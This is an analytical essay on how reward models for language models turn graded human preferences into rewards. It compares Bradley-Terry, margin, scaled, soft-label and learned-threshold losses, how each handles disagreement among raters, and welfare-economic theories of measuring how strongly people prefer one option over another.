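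Regression gives each response its own target, which also fixes the gap between them. Wang and colleagues point out that regression scores stay roughly within the range of the training data, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a reader can interpret a single score without comparing it to another. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave responses on one benchmark scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better response in its pair as the worse one.

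Regression treats the steps of the scale as equal, so a rise from 0 to 1 counts as much as a rise from 3 to 4. A one-unit gap in reward means one step on the raters' form rather than a 73% win rate, so a gap of 2 means different things in the two kinds of model.

### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues begin with a model of how a rater chooses a grade. The rater forms an impression of how much better one response is, which equals the reward gap plus some random noise. Thresholds divide the range of possible impressions into seven stretches, with three grades in favour of each response and a middle stretch for no preference. The rater reports the stretch that the impression falls in. Training learns the thresholds from the data together with the rewards, so no one has to decide in advance how much "better" is worth. Statisticians have long used this type of model, called ordered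 logit, for survey answers. In symbols, with t_k as the threshold where grade *k* begins:

P(grade k or stronger) = 1 / (1 + e^−(gap − t_k))

Suppose training has put the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with mirror images on the other side, and that the current gap between poems A and B is 2. The model then predicts the rater's answer as follows:

| Rater's answer | Chance |
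|---|---|
| A much better | 27% |
| A better | 35% |
| A slightly better | 20% |
| No preference | 11% |
| B better to any degree | 8% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the grade the rater reported. If the rater said "better", the loss is 1.04, and training pushes the gap slightly wider until it reaches 2.25, halfway between the thresholds on either side of that grade. Beyond 2.25, training narrows the gap. The top grade has no upper threshold, so training always widens its gap. Its loss is log(1 + e^−(gap − 3)), which is Llama 2's margin loss with a margin of 3. At least for the top grade, then, the margin can be interpreted as the gap at which raters start to say "much better". Unlike in Llama 2, the data determine the margin here.

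Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a variant, the all-threshold loss, which drops the probabilities and adds a penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. A pair that is several grades off therefore incurs several penalties.

When the thresholds are learned too, the loss can fall just because the rewards and thresholds get larger. In the example, multiplying everything by ten raises the gap to 20 and the thresholds around "better" to 15 and 30. The predicted chance of that grade rises from 35% to 99% and the loss drops from 1.04 to less than 0.01, though nothing about the poems or the rater has changed. Afsharrad and colleagues prove in general that if the rewards already place every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the total loss, which approaches zero as that number grows. So no finite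 set of rewards and thresholds minimizes the loss.

The penalty for a pair on the wrong side of a threshold grows with the multiplication, so inconsistent data limit the growth of the thresholds and rewards. However, a large neural network can nearly memorise its training pairs. When the researchers trained without any safeguard, the thresholds and rewards grew together throughout the run. They therefore added a penalty on the squared size of the thresholds, and the rewards settled at about 0 to 2 for chosen responses in the training data and −2 to −4 for rejected ones.

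The penalty affects how much preference strength a reward gap represents. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the raters' inconsistency sets the unit of reward. If a model fits its training pairs perfectly, no inconsistency remains to set the unit, and the penalty sets it instead. Afsharrad and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0 to 10 and found that the best ones lay between 0.1 and 5, depending on the base model and dataset. Stronger penalties gave slightly smaller rewards. The strength that a gap of 1 represents therefore depends partly on a setting they chose to keep training stable.

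Afsharrad and colleagues also compared thresholds that mirror each other with thresholds that may differ on the two sides. Mirrored thresholds make sense if it doesn't matter which response the rater saw first. Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of HelpSteer2-Preference pairs and the first in 36.5%, which could reflect a bias towards whatever they read last or stronger models having written more of the second responses. Even so, the mirrored version usually did better in Afsharrad and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it has fewer numbers to learn.

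Every rater in this model has the same thresholds, which is a large assumption if the aim is to compare the strengths of different people's preferences.

### How the methods compare on benchmarks

Most comparisons of these losses use RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks. Each has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model gets the task right if it scores the better response higher. The overall figure averages the results on ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same base model with each loss, both from scratch and starting from a regression model that had already learned to predict helpfulness:

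| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model by itself scored 93.0, so only the scaled loss improved on it. In training from scratch, the scaled loss beat the plain loss by 1.2 points, and adding a margin gave no improvement. The scaled loss was better on hard chat (83.5 against 80.3) and safety (93.2 against 90.5) but worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9).

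Even the 1.2-point difference is uncertain, because with 2,985 tasks, chance moves a score near 92% by about half a point. Wang and colleagues also evaluated up to four checkpoints of each model on RewardBench and reported the best, which inflates all the scores and can change their order. They conclude that regression and the scaled loss do about equally well, and that the choice between them matters less than whether training uses all the information the raters gave.

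Afsharrad and colleagues ran a broader comparison with smaller models. They trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with three different base models and tested on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another benchmark of the same kind, for a total of twelve comparisons. The ordinal loss with mirrored thresholds had the best average in seven and the all-threshold loss in one. A hand-set method won the other four: scaling twice, the margin once and soft labels once. Their RewardBench averages for models trained on HelpSteer2 show how much the ranking depends on the base model:

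| Base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Mirrored thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |

Soft labels came last of these four with two base models and first with the third. Afsharrad and colleagues report that mirrored thresholds beat the hand-set methods by 2 to 5% on average. They ran each experiment with a single random seed, so it is unclear how much of any gap would remain in a second run.

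To test the effect of noisy labels, they moved a share of the training labels by one level, which they call systematic shift noise, and tested the resulting models as before. The average RewardBench score ranged from 80.8 to 84.6 depending on the share, against 84.3 with clean labels, and was highest when they had moved every label. They say these variations are not meaningfully different from the baseline. By that standard, a lead of 2 to 5 points in the main comparison isn't clearly meaningful either.

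The name of the test is also misleading. Afsharrad and colleagues present it as a model of raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, and conclude that the learned thresholds absorb the bias. But the simulation moved each label up or down at random with equal probability, so no simulated rater had a consistent bias for the thresholds to absorb. A shift of one level also never reverses a preference, because the weakest grade can fall only as far as "no preference". The benchmarks check only which response scores higher, so it is unsurprising that the results hardly changed. Completely random labels often do reverse the preference, and when the researchers used them instead, the average fell to 75.7 with half the labels replaced and to 53.2, close to guessing, with all of them replaced.

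### Direction and strength

Nearly all of these benchmark results share that limitation. Multiplying every reward by ten, or replacing each reward with its rank, would not change the RewardBench score. A loss can therefore score highest on RewardBench because grades help the trained model identify the better response, even if the gaps between its rewards are a poor measure of how much better that response is. Most developers want a model that identifies the better response, and the tests are suitable for that purpose. But they provide almost no evidence about whether the rewards can be used in a utilitarian sum, which depends on the size of the gaps.

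A few results do bear on size. Touvron and colleagues collected three human ratings of each answer's quality on a seven-point scale and found that the average reward rose with the average rating. This shows that the scores track quality on average, but not that equal gaps in reward match equal gaps in quality.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested strength more directly by having models predict the exact grade of 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. Their mirrored-threshold model was exactly right on 29.7% of the pairs, within one level on 72.5% and within two on 92.9%. For comparison, they froze models trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses and fitted thresholds to them. The best of these was exactly right on 16.1% of the pairs and within one level on 48.7%.

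If the test pairs have the same mix of grades as the whole dataset, a model that always answered "no preference" would be exactly right on 22% of them and within one level on 55%. The mirrored-threshold model does modestly better than that, and the three older methods do worse. The margin and scaled models were exactly right on 29.2% and 27.2% of their training pairs, so they had probably memorised part of the training data, and thresholds that suited the memorised gaps didn't suit new ones. The soft-label model was exactly right on only 14.7% of its training pairs and 12.9% of the test pairs, so memorisation doesn't explain its result. The mirrored-threshold model probably memorised too, since its exact accuracy was 60.2% in training and about half that on the test. It did better on HelpSteer3, where about 55% of its predictions on validation data were exactly right and 85% were within one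 level. NVIDIA's revised rules tie the grades there to separate scores, which may make them easier to predict.

On RewardBench, a model trained with the plain loss ranked 433 pairs wrongly, scoring the worse response 3.8 points higher on average. The mirrored-threshold model ranked 282 wrongly, with an average margin of only 0.5 points. Afsharrad and colleagues call this drop in the average margin an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. Making fewer errors is real progress on this benchmark, but the reduction in their size is hard to interpret, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps all of the mirrored-threshold model's rewards small and the plain loss has no such penalty. Part of the 87% may only reflect a smaller scale. A fair comparison would divide the size of each error by the typical reward gap of the model that made it.

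### What developers use

Some developers train on preference strength. NVIDIA used its scaled loss for the reward model it released with HelpSteer2-Preference, then used that reward model to train a chat model. Apple has used soft labels. With Llama 3, Meta moved away from training on strength and kept the grades mainly for selecting data, which NVIDIA also uses them for.

The plain loss remains the usual choice, as Lambert's account suggests. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues wrote that reward modelling still revolved around two objectives, the Bradley-Terry loss on plain choices and regression on scores. They trained 40 models on HelpSteer2-Preference with the plain loss, although that dataset records the strength of every preference. Replacing the popular Llama base models with the best alternative of similar size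 improved results by 3% to 14%. A developer could easily overlook the 1.2 points that Wang and colleagues gained from the grades when changing the base model can help this much.

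## What the losses do when raters disagree

The examples so far had one grade for each pair of answers, but several raters may judge the same pair, and they often disagree. In MultiPref, a public dataset, two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs on a five-point scale, and they disagreed 50.1% of the time, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). A reward model gives each answer a single score, so training has to resolve these disagreements. In a utilitarian sum, a few people who care a great deal can outweigh a larger number who barely care. Whether a loss function allows this depends largely on numbers its designer chose.

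### A weak majority against a strong minority

Suppose 100 raters compare poems A and B. Sixty call A "slightly better" and forty call B "significantly better". If these grades count as 1 and 3, A collects 60 points and B collects 120, so the sum favours B. The results below are calculated from this example. For each loss formula, they give the reward gap that minimises the total loss over the 100 raters. A positive gap means the reward model scores A higher.

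The plain loss ignores the grades. As in the earlier example of 73 raters against 27, the gap settles at the logarithm of the ratio of the two camps' sizes, which An, Nakshbandi and Du prove in *Differential Voting* (2026). Here that is ln(60/40), or 0.405, so A wins, but only because the grades were discarded. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), which treats each grade as a number between 0 and 1, warns that merging "slightly better" with "better" loses information.

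The margin loss uses the grades, but A still gets the higher reward. With Llama 2's larger margins, 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "significantly better", each of the sixty raters who slightly prefer A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.73 when the gap is 0. Each of the forty who significantly prefer B pushes it down with a strength of 0.95. The totals are 43.9 upwards and 38.1 downwards, so the gap rises until they balance at 0.40, almost exactly where the plain loss put it.

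The strong minority loses because no rater's push can exceed 1 in this loss, however large the margin. At a gap of 0, a margin of 3 already produces a push of 0.95, so a margin of 30 would add only 0.05. With margins of 1 and 3, B wins only if A's majority is below 56.6%, and with Llama 2's smaller margins of 1/3 and 1, only if it is below 55.7%. Even a rater with a margin of 0 pushes with a strength of 0.5 at a gap of 0, so one strong preference can never count for more than two weak ones, and a majority above two thirds wins whatever margins the developer picks.

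The scaled loss has no such cap, because it multiplies each rater's gradient by the grade. The forty strong preferences weigh as much as 120 weak ones, so the gap settles at ln(60/120), or −0.69, and B wins. A would need more than 75% of the raters to win. On a single pair, this loss always picks the same winner as summing the grades would.

Soft labels might assign a probability of 0.75 to "slightly better" and 0.95 to "significantly better". The sixty raters' labels then say that A should win 75% of the time, and the other forty's say 5%. The average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 47%, which corresponds to a gap of −0.12. B wins narrowly, and A would need a majority above about 64% to win.

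The threshold model of Afsharrad and colleagues also favours B with the thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 from the earlier example. The sixty raters' labels fit best at a gap of about 1, halfway between the thresholds around their grade, while the forty raters' labels fit better the further B is ahead. The fitted gap is −0.51.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that least-squares regression on separate scores recovers the average of people's utilities, even when the model doesn't know who gave which score. If sixty raters score A one point above B and forty score B three points above A, the regression puts A 0.6 points below B, which is the average difference. A utilitarian would want this result, provided that a point means the same to everyone.

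| Loss | Gap (positive favours A) | Weak preferences that balance one strong one | Majority A needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +0.41 | 1 | 50% |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | +0.40 | 1.3 | 56.6% |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | −0.12 | 1.8 | 64.3% |
| Thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | −0.51 | 2.2 | 68.4% |
| Scaled by 1 and 3 | −0.69 | 3 | 75% |
| Regression on scores | −0.60 | 3 | 75% |

Each of these losses has a single lowest point, so the winner is the poem that the raters, on balance, push towards when the gap is 0. The third column compares the sizes of those pushes. This example has 1.5 weak preferences for every strong one, so B wins whenever a loss gives a strong preference more than 1.5 times the weight of a weak one.

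The developer, not the raters, supplied that ratio, often without thinking of it as a ratio, and a modest change to it can reverse the result. If the soft label for "slightly better" were 0.85 instead of 0.75, the average target would be 53% instead of 47%, and A would win. Both labels are reasonable guesses about what "slightly better" means. The threshold model is a partial exception because it estimates the thresholds from data.

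One could defend the margin loss as a safeguard against exaggeration. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their judgments, and grades make this easy. Under the scaled loss, a rater who says "significantly better" instead of "slightly better" triples their influence. If all sixty supporters of A did this, the weights would be equal again and A would win by 0.405, as under the plain loss. Under the margin loss, with margins of 1 and 3, the same exaggeration adds only 30% to a rater's push at a gap of 0. But the margin loss limits the influence of raters who really do care more just as much as that of raters who exaggerate.

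A ratio of 3 may also be far too low. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority a little and seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college. Suppose that 80% of the customers slightly prefer the version without the grant and 20% strongly prefer the version with it. Even the scaled loss favours the majority, by a weight of 80 to 60 (20 × 3). A utilitarian would side with the minority if they care more than four times as much as the majority, which seems likely here, but they can't report a preference stronger than "significantly better".

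In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead set the margin by how far a group agrees, from 1 if the judges are unanimous to 0 if they split evenly. They describe it as a measure of how strongly the group as a whole prefers an answer. To save money, they sampled the judgments from a language model instead of asking more people. For the two poems, a 60/40 split gives a margin of 0.2 whichever poem a particular rater chose, so all 100 raters have equal weight and A wins. This suits their aim of predicting what share of users would prefer each answer. They also call the method utilitarian, with everyone weighted equally, but it ignores how much each person cares, so two summaries that differ only by a typo could receive the maximum margin.

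### Adding a third answer

These results hold for a single pair of answers. With more answers, even the plain loss can favour the minority's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the plain loss ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer.

Suppose there is a third poem, C. The sixty raters who prefer A to B put C last. The forty who prefer B put C second and A last. The shares of raters who choose the row poem over the column poem are then:

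| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

B now has the highest total, and the plain loss puts it 0.31 above A, although 60% of the raters still prefer A to B. One can read the number of places between two poems as a crude measure of preference strength. The minority ranks A two places below B, while the majority ranks B only one place below A. But that number depends on which other poems the raters saw. If C were a poem that the majority ranked between A and B and the minority ranked last, A would win comfortably.

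An and colleagues criticize the plain loss because it can pass over an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative. Their substitute approximates Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins and ignores the margins, so A would win here. A preference utilitarian would object to the plain loss for a different reason. On this view, the majority's favourite should sometimes lose, but only because the minority cares more, and the position of a third poem is weak evidence of that.

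Real training differs from these calculations more than the third poem suggests. In practice, developers collect few comparisons, and the reward model has to generalise from them to other prompts and responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) obtains the Borda result only after removing both of these features. If only one person judges each pair, the disagreement appears between similar pairs. A reward model might learn from one rater that rhyme is slightly good and from another that it is very bad, and its score for a new rhymed poem will depend on both. The ratios in the first table still describe how hard each grade pushes when the gap is 0, but they aren't enough to calculate the final gap, because the same parameters also have to fit thousands of unrelated comparisons.

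A single score also hides disagreement. Two answers can receive the same score because nobody cares which they get or because two large groups want opposite things. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can then use a wide range as a sign that people's judgments conflict, though not to decide whose judgment should prevail.

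### Cleaning the data first

A developer can also remove the disagreement before training. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA asked Scale AI to have three to five people grade each pair independently. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest grades for each pair and dropped the pair if those grades spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the tasks. In their example, the grades are −3, −1, 2 and 3, and the pair is dropped because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. For the remaining pairs, they averaged the three grades and rounded to the nearest whole number. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to 0, because they considered these preferences too uncertain to train on.

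Now give the two poems to five raters in the same 60/40 proportion, with positive grades favouring A:

1, 1, 1, −3, −3

The closest three grades are all 1, so the pair passes the filter, and the training data record that A is slightly better. The average of all five grades is −0.6, which would round to a slight preference for B. The training data leave out the grades of the two people with the strongest feelings, so the pair looks like one on which everybody agreed.

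The result also depends on how many people judged the pair. If four raters split evenly, with grades of 1, 1, −3 and −3, any three of the grades span four points, so the pair is dropped. The same happens if three raters give 1, 1 and −3. A minority with a strong preference can remove a pair when the group is small, but with five raters a minority of two can't even get the pair dropped.

Under these rules, whenever a pair with three usable grades reached training, the three raters whose grades counted had agreed on which response was better. Raters could not mark a tie, so three grades that point in different directions and span at most two points must be a mixture of 1s and −1s. Their average is a third of a point either way, which rounds to 0, so the pair is dropped. Wang and colleagues found that the scaled loss did well on these data, but no training pair had a strong minority opposing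 a weak majority among the grades that counted.

They report the effect of the cleaning as an improvement in agreement. Their measure is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in grade much more than small ones. It is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| Stage | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All grades | 0.489 |
| Closest three, without widely spread pairs | 0.843 |
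| Also without pairs that average to 0 | 0.878 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the data are reliable, but discarding the grades that disagree would raise kappa whether those grades were mistakes or sincere differences. The last figure describes only the grades left after they had removed most of the disagreement. The first figure describes the raters, and Wang and colleagues comment that it seems hard to get people to agree on both the direction and the strength of a preference.

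The cleaning is reasonable if outlying grades are usually errors. A rater may misread the prompt or click the wrong option, and a stray −3 would badly distort the average. In Wang and colleagues' tests, their scaled loss reached 93.7 on RewardBench with the cleaning, 92.7 when they kept the widely spread pairs, and 92.3 when they also used all the grades instead of the closest three. They attribute the drop to noise. However, RewardBench tests whether a model finds the generally accepted answer, so these scores can't show whether the cleaning hurt a minority with a strong and legitimate preference.

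The minority may be right by NVIDIA's own standards. Since the guidelines put differences in correctness at the top of the scale, the two raters who call B much better may be the ones who looked up a fact and found that A had it wrong. The procedure would then discard the most careful ratings.

Outsiders often can't check what such procedures removed. *Whose Gold?* reports that the original HelpSteer2 scores are already averaged, with no record of who gave them, and that datasets that keep each person's judgments are scarce. Disagreements also don't reliably cancel out over a large dataset, as some argue they do. When the researchers ranked six AI models using the majority judgments of crowdworkers and then those of experts, the two rankings were identical, although the groups disagreed on many individual pairs. But this was largely because the list was short. The same disturbance reordered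 a list of ten models with a probability of 0.86. Even when the average ranking of models is stable, many people may get answers they strongly dislike.

### From scores to a trained model

Even if the gaps between a reward model's scores reflect the strength of people's preferences, how much that strength affects the chatbot depends on how developers use the scores. Llama 2 illustrates two ways of using them.

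For the earlier versions of the model, Meta generated several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and trained the model to imitate it. This uses only the order of the scores within a prompt. Each prompt supplies one winning response, as each voter casts one ballot, and the training example is the same whether that response beats the runner-up by 0.1 or by 5.

For later versions, Meta added reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward over all prompts, so the size of the gap between two responses' rewards matters. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write either of two responses to a prompt, and the penalty for moving away from that model has a weight of 1. The trained model best balances reward and penalty by writing the higher-reward response 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3.

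The same parameters produce every response, so training on one prompt affects others, and a large reward gap on one prompt can outweigh a smaller gap on another. Suppose Ana asks the chatbot for recipes and Ben asks it about programming. The reward model scores short answers 2 points higher on Ana's prompts and long answers 1 point higher on Ben's. Making all answers shorter would raise the average reward by half a point, so reinforcement learning would favour it. Imitating the best response to each prompt would give the model one short example and one long one, so neither length would be favoured.

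Averaging rewards therefore lets a gain on one prompt offset a loss on another, even when the prompts come from different people. A unit of reward on Ana's recipe prompts counts as much as a unit on Ben's programming prompts, even if the raters who judged recipes used "significantly better" more freely than those who judged programs. NVIDIA's multilingual raters, for example, gave weaker grades than its English-language ones. A loss that multiplies by the grade would give their comparisons less weight, and users who write in those languages less influence, even if the difference came from how each vendor trained its raters.

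Llama 2's developers also rescaled the rewards before using them, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, to make training more stable and to balance the rewards against the penalty. Because the same transformation applies to every reward in a batch, the gaps between rewards keep their relative sizes but lose their overall scale. If everyone in the data had cared twice as much, and all the rewards had doubled, the rescaled rewards would be identical.

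The rescaling also hides a choice about units. Llama 2 had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta used the safety score if a prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or if the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then rescaled the combined scores together, which made a unit from one model interchangeable with a unit from the other, although the models had learned from raters who followed different guidelines. Neither set of comparisons measures how much helpfulness a given gain in safety is worth.

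Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that plain choices can never supply such an exchange rate. Their theorem says that no training method that sees only which response is better can always select the model that the developer would most prefer among those within reach. The proof needs just two models and two prompts:

1. The first model gives the better answer to prompt 1, and the second model gives the better answer to prompt 2. The models are otherwise identical.
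2. One developer cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model. Another cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt.
3. Their choices are the same, so they produce the same training data.
4. A method that receives the same data makes the same selection, which is wrong for one of the two developers.

In the example that motivates the theorem, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the wording of answers to two other prompts, so the second model wins on two prompts out of three. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in wording 0.2, the first model is far better overall, but the choices alone contain no information about the size of the improvements.

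Whitfill and Slocum also show that two sets of rewards express the same preference between models only if one can turn the first into the second by multiplying every reward by the same positive factor and adding a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. Ana's and Ben's utilities had to meet the same condition, with people in place of prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is about one person's preferences, the developer's, and they state that they aren't combining the preferences of different people. But their proof also applies to a utilitarian developer if Ana writes prompt 1 and Ben writes prompt 2. How much the developer should care about each prompt then depends on how much Ana and Ben care, which their choices don't reveal.

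The result shows that a method that uses only choices is not guaranteed to select the right model. Such a method could still do so most of the time, and would whenever the important prompts and the numerous ones favour the same model. Whitfill and Slocum offer evidence that trade-offs arise in practice. They followed 100 validation examples while training a model with Direct Preference Optimization. The total loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts the loss was higher at the end of training than at the start. Some of those increases could come from mislabelled examples or overfitting, so 27% is not an estimate of how often training raises the loss on one prompt to lower it on another.

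The proof still applies to grades, although it covers fewer cases. Under NVIDIA's original guidelines, the film's wrong release year and the wrong payroll formula lead to the same grade. Suppose one model avoids only the first error and another avoids only the second. A developer who thinks the payroll error matters a hundred times more and a developer who thinks the two matter equally would give identical grades, so any method would have to train the same model for both.

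## Strength inferred from how consistently people choose

Raters who only pick a winner don't report how strongly they prefer it, but a reward model trained on their choices still produces reward gaps of different sizes. If 60% of choices favour poem A over poem B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 0.4, and if 99% do, it gives 4.6. Interpreting these gaps as preference strengths assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more. If that assumption held, developers would not need to collect strength grades or work out what they mean.

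### Noise as a unit

The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived from a simple model of how a rater chooses. The rater forms an impression of each response, equal to how much they value it plus a random error, and picks the response with the better impression. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of picking response A over response B is the logistic function of A's value minus B's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the error distribution has a fixed shape for every response.

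The formula therefore fixes the amount of noise in people's choices, so a reward gap is a difference in value measured in units of that noise. If every rater's choices became twice as noisy but the raters cared as much as before, every reward gap would halve.

The measure also becomes imprecise when raters are nearly unanimous. At a gap of 5 the worse response wins about once in 150 choices, and at a gap of 7 about once in 1,100, so telling those gaps apart reliably would take thousands of choices between the same two responses. If all of a hundred raters pick A, no finite gap fits best, and the fitted gap grows until training ends or other comparisons that share the same parameters limit it.

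### Just-noticeable differences

The idea of measuring people's welfare by how finely they can tell things apart is much older than reward models. Psychologists in the nineteenth century found that someone holding two similar weights often can't tell which is heavier. They defined the just-noticeable difference as the smallest increase a person detects with some fixed probability, typically 75%. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed it as the unit of utility: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

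Economists soon lost interest in units of utility. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace how Vilfredo Pareto and his followers found that they could explain consumer demand from the order of people's preferences alone. On this view, which Baccelli and Mongin call ordinalism, preferences only rank options and choices only reveal the ranking, so it makes no sense to say that someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than they prefer tea to herbal tea. In 1934 the economist Oskar Lange tried to bring such comparisons back, but R. G. D. Allen, one of Pareto's followers, objected that no act of choice could express them. He thought the only evidence would come from introspection or from asking people, which is how grades are collected.

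Allen overlooked that people don't always choose the same way. In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz returned to Edgeworth's idea in *Social Welfare Functions Based on Individual Rankings*. They supposed that each person can distinguish only a limited number of levels of satisfaction, and that a move from one level to the next has the same ethical weight for everybody. On these assumptions, society should choose the option with the highest total when everyone's levels are added up. However, the number of levels one can observe between two options depends on which others are available, because an intermediate level can be observed only if some option falls at that level.

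How often a person chooses one option over another gives a finer measure of preference strength than levels do. Davidson and Marschak's *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958) starts from the observation that a person offered the same options twice may choose differently, even when the circumstances seem the same. If someone picks A over B more reliably than C over D, this can be read as a larger difference in utility between A and B. In the same year, Gérard Debreu found conditions under which that reading is possible. As Ryan states in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (2015), these conditions guarantee a utility scale on which the chance of choosing one option over another always rises with the difference in utility between them.

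Debreu's central condition, which experimenters can test, is that if people choose A over B at least as often as C over D, they must also choose A over C at least as often as B over D. This has to hold if differences on a single scale determine the choices, since a − b ≥ c − d implies a − c ≥ b − d.

Even when choices pass the test, the scale depends on a convention. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish utility functions that are fixed, up to their unit and zero, under any formula from those that are fixed only within a given formula. Bradley-Terry rewards are the second kind. For example, three poems with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced, but the original 1952 formula predicts the same choices from strengths of 1, 2.72 and 7.39, where the upper step is 2.7 times as large as the lower one. The choices don't show whether satisfaction follows the rewards or the strengths, so one has to stipulate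 that equally reliable choices mean equal differences in satisfaction.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, defend Edgeworth's proposal in full. They build on a model by the psychologist Duncan Luce, who pointed out that nobody can tell a cup of coffee with one grain of sugar from a cup with two, though most people care how sweet their coffee is. In the model, a person prefers x to y only if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold δ:

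x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) − u(y) > δ

One can then count the steps of size δ between two options. If there are between four and five steps from x to y but only one or two from y to z, we can meaningfully say that the person prefers x to y more than y to z. Dividing each person's utility by their own δ also gives a common unit for comparing people. If a policy raises Ana's utility by two steps and lowers Ben's by one, Argenziano and Gilboa say that Ana prefers it more than Ben opposes it.

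They grant that this alone does not oblige society to side with Ana, so they add an axiom. When a change affects only one person, society should prefer it if and only if that person does, so a difference the person can't notice doesn't matter to society either. From this they prove that society must maximise a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is the inverse of their δ. The principle is "one person, one jnd" (just-noticeable difference). They think it captures common moral intuitions. For example, a disabled driver should get the nearer parking space because they notice every extra hundred metres from the car park and a healthy driver may not.

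In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater chooses the response with the higher reward 75% of the time when the two rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. A developer who fitted a separate reward model to each rater's choices and added up the rewards across raters would therefore be counting Edgeworth's units, each equal to about 1.10 points of reward.

Inferring strength from consistency may confuse noticing a difference with caring about it. Argenziano and Gilboa discuss two people sharing two bottles of wine, one of which experts consider exquisite. The rule gives that bottle to the connoisseur, because the other person can't tell the wines apart. They accept that this looks unfair, and suggest that it does because the novice could learn. If the model includes later periods, it can be worth giving the novice some of the good wine now, so that they learn to notice more differences in future.

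This answer fits chatbots less well. An experienced programmer can see many grades of quality between two scripts that look alike to a beginner, so the rule favours the programmer's preferences, even when the beginner's payroll depends on the script. Worse, if a patient can't tell safe medical advice from dangerous advice, there is no noticeable difference between them for the patient, and by the axiom there is none for society either. Harsanyi's true preferences would avoid this problem, since they are the preferences the patient would have if they knew the relevant facts, but the patient's actual choices don't reveal them.

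### Careful raters look like intense ones

The worry becomes precise once the formula allows raters to differ in how reliably they choose. Call a rater's choice consistency *c*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−c(U_A − U_B))

Only the product of *c* and the utility difference affects the probability, so choices can reveal only the product. Suppose that Ana takes her time over every comparison and Ben rushes:

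| Rater | Utility difference | Consistency | Product | Picks the response they value more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Ben, if he cares as much as Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Ben, if he cares six times as much | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 95% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted separately to Ana's and Ben's choices could give Ana a gap six times as wide as Ben's even if they cared equally. It could also give them the same gap even if Ben cared six times as much as Ana.

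The error can reverse a utilitarian sum. Suppose Ana prefers A by 1 unit of utility and Ben prefers B by 4, so B should win by 3. If the gaps inferred from their choices are 3 for Ana and 2 for Ben, A wins by 1.

Asking Ben the same question a thousand times would only measure more precisely the product of how strongly he prefers one answer and how carefully he chooses. Asking him about other pairs would show that he cares, say, twice as much about one pair as another, but only if he is equally careful with both. A rater who is a professional programmer and knows little about poetry may choose reliably between programs and erratically between poems, regardless of which matters more to them. No number of answers from Ben would show how his unit of utility compares with Ana's, or determine the arbitrary factor on his utilities in the choice between short and long answers.

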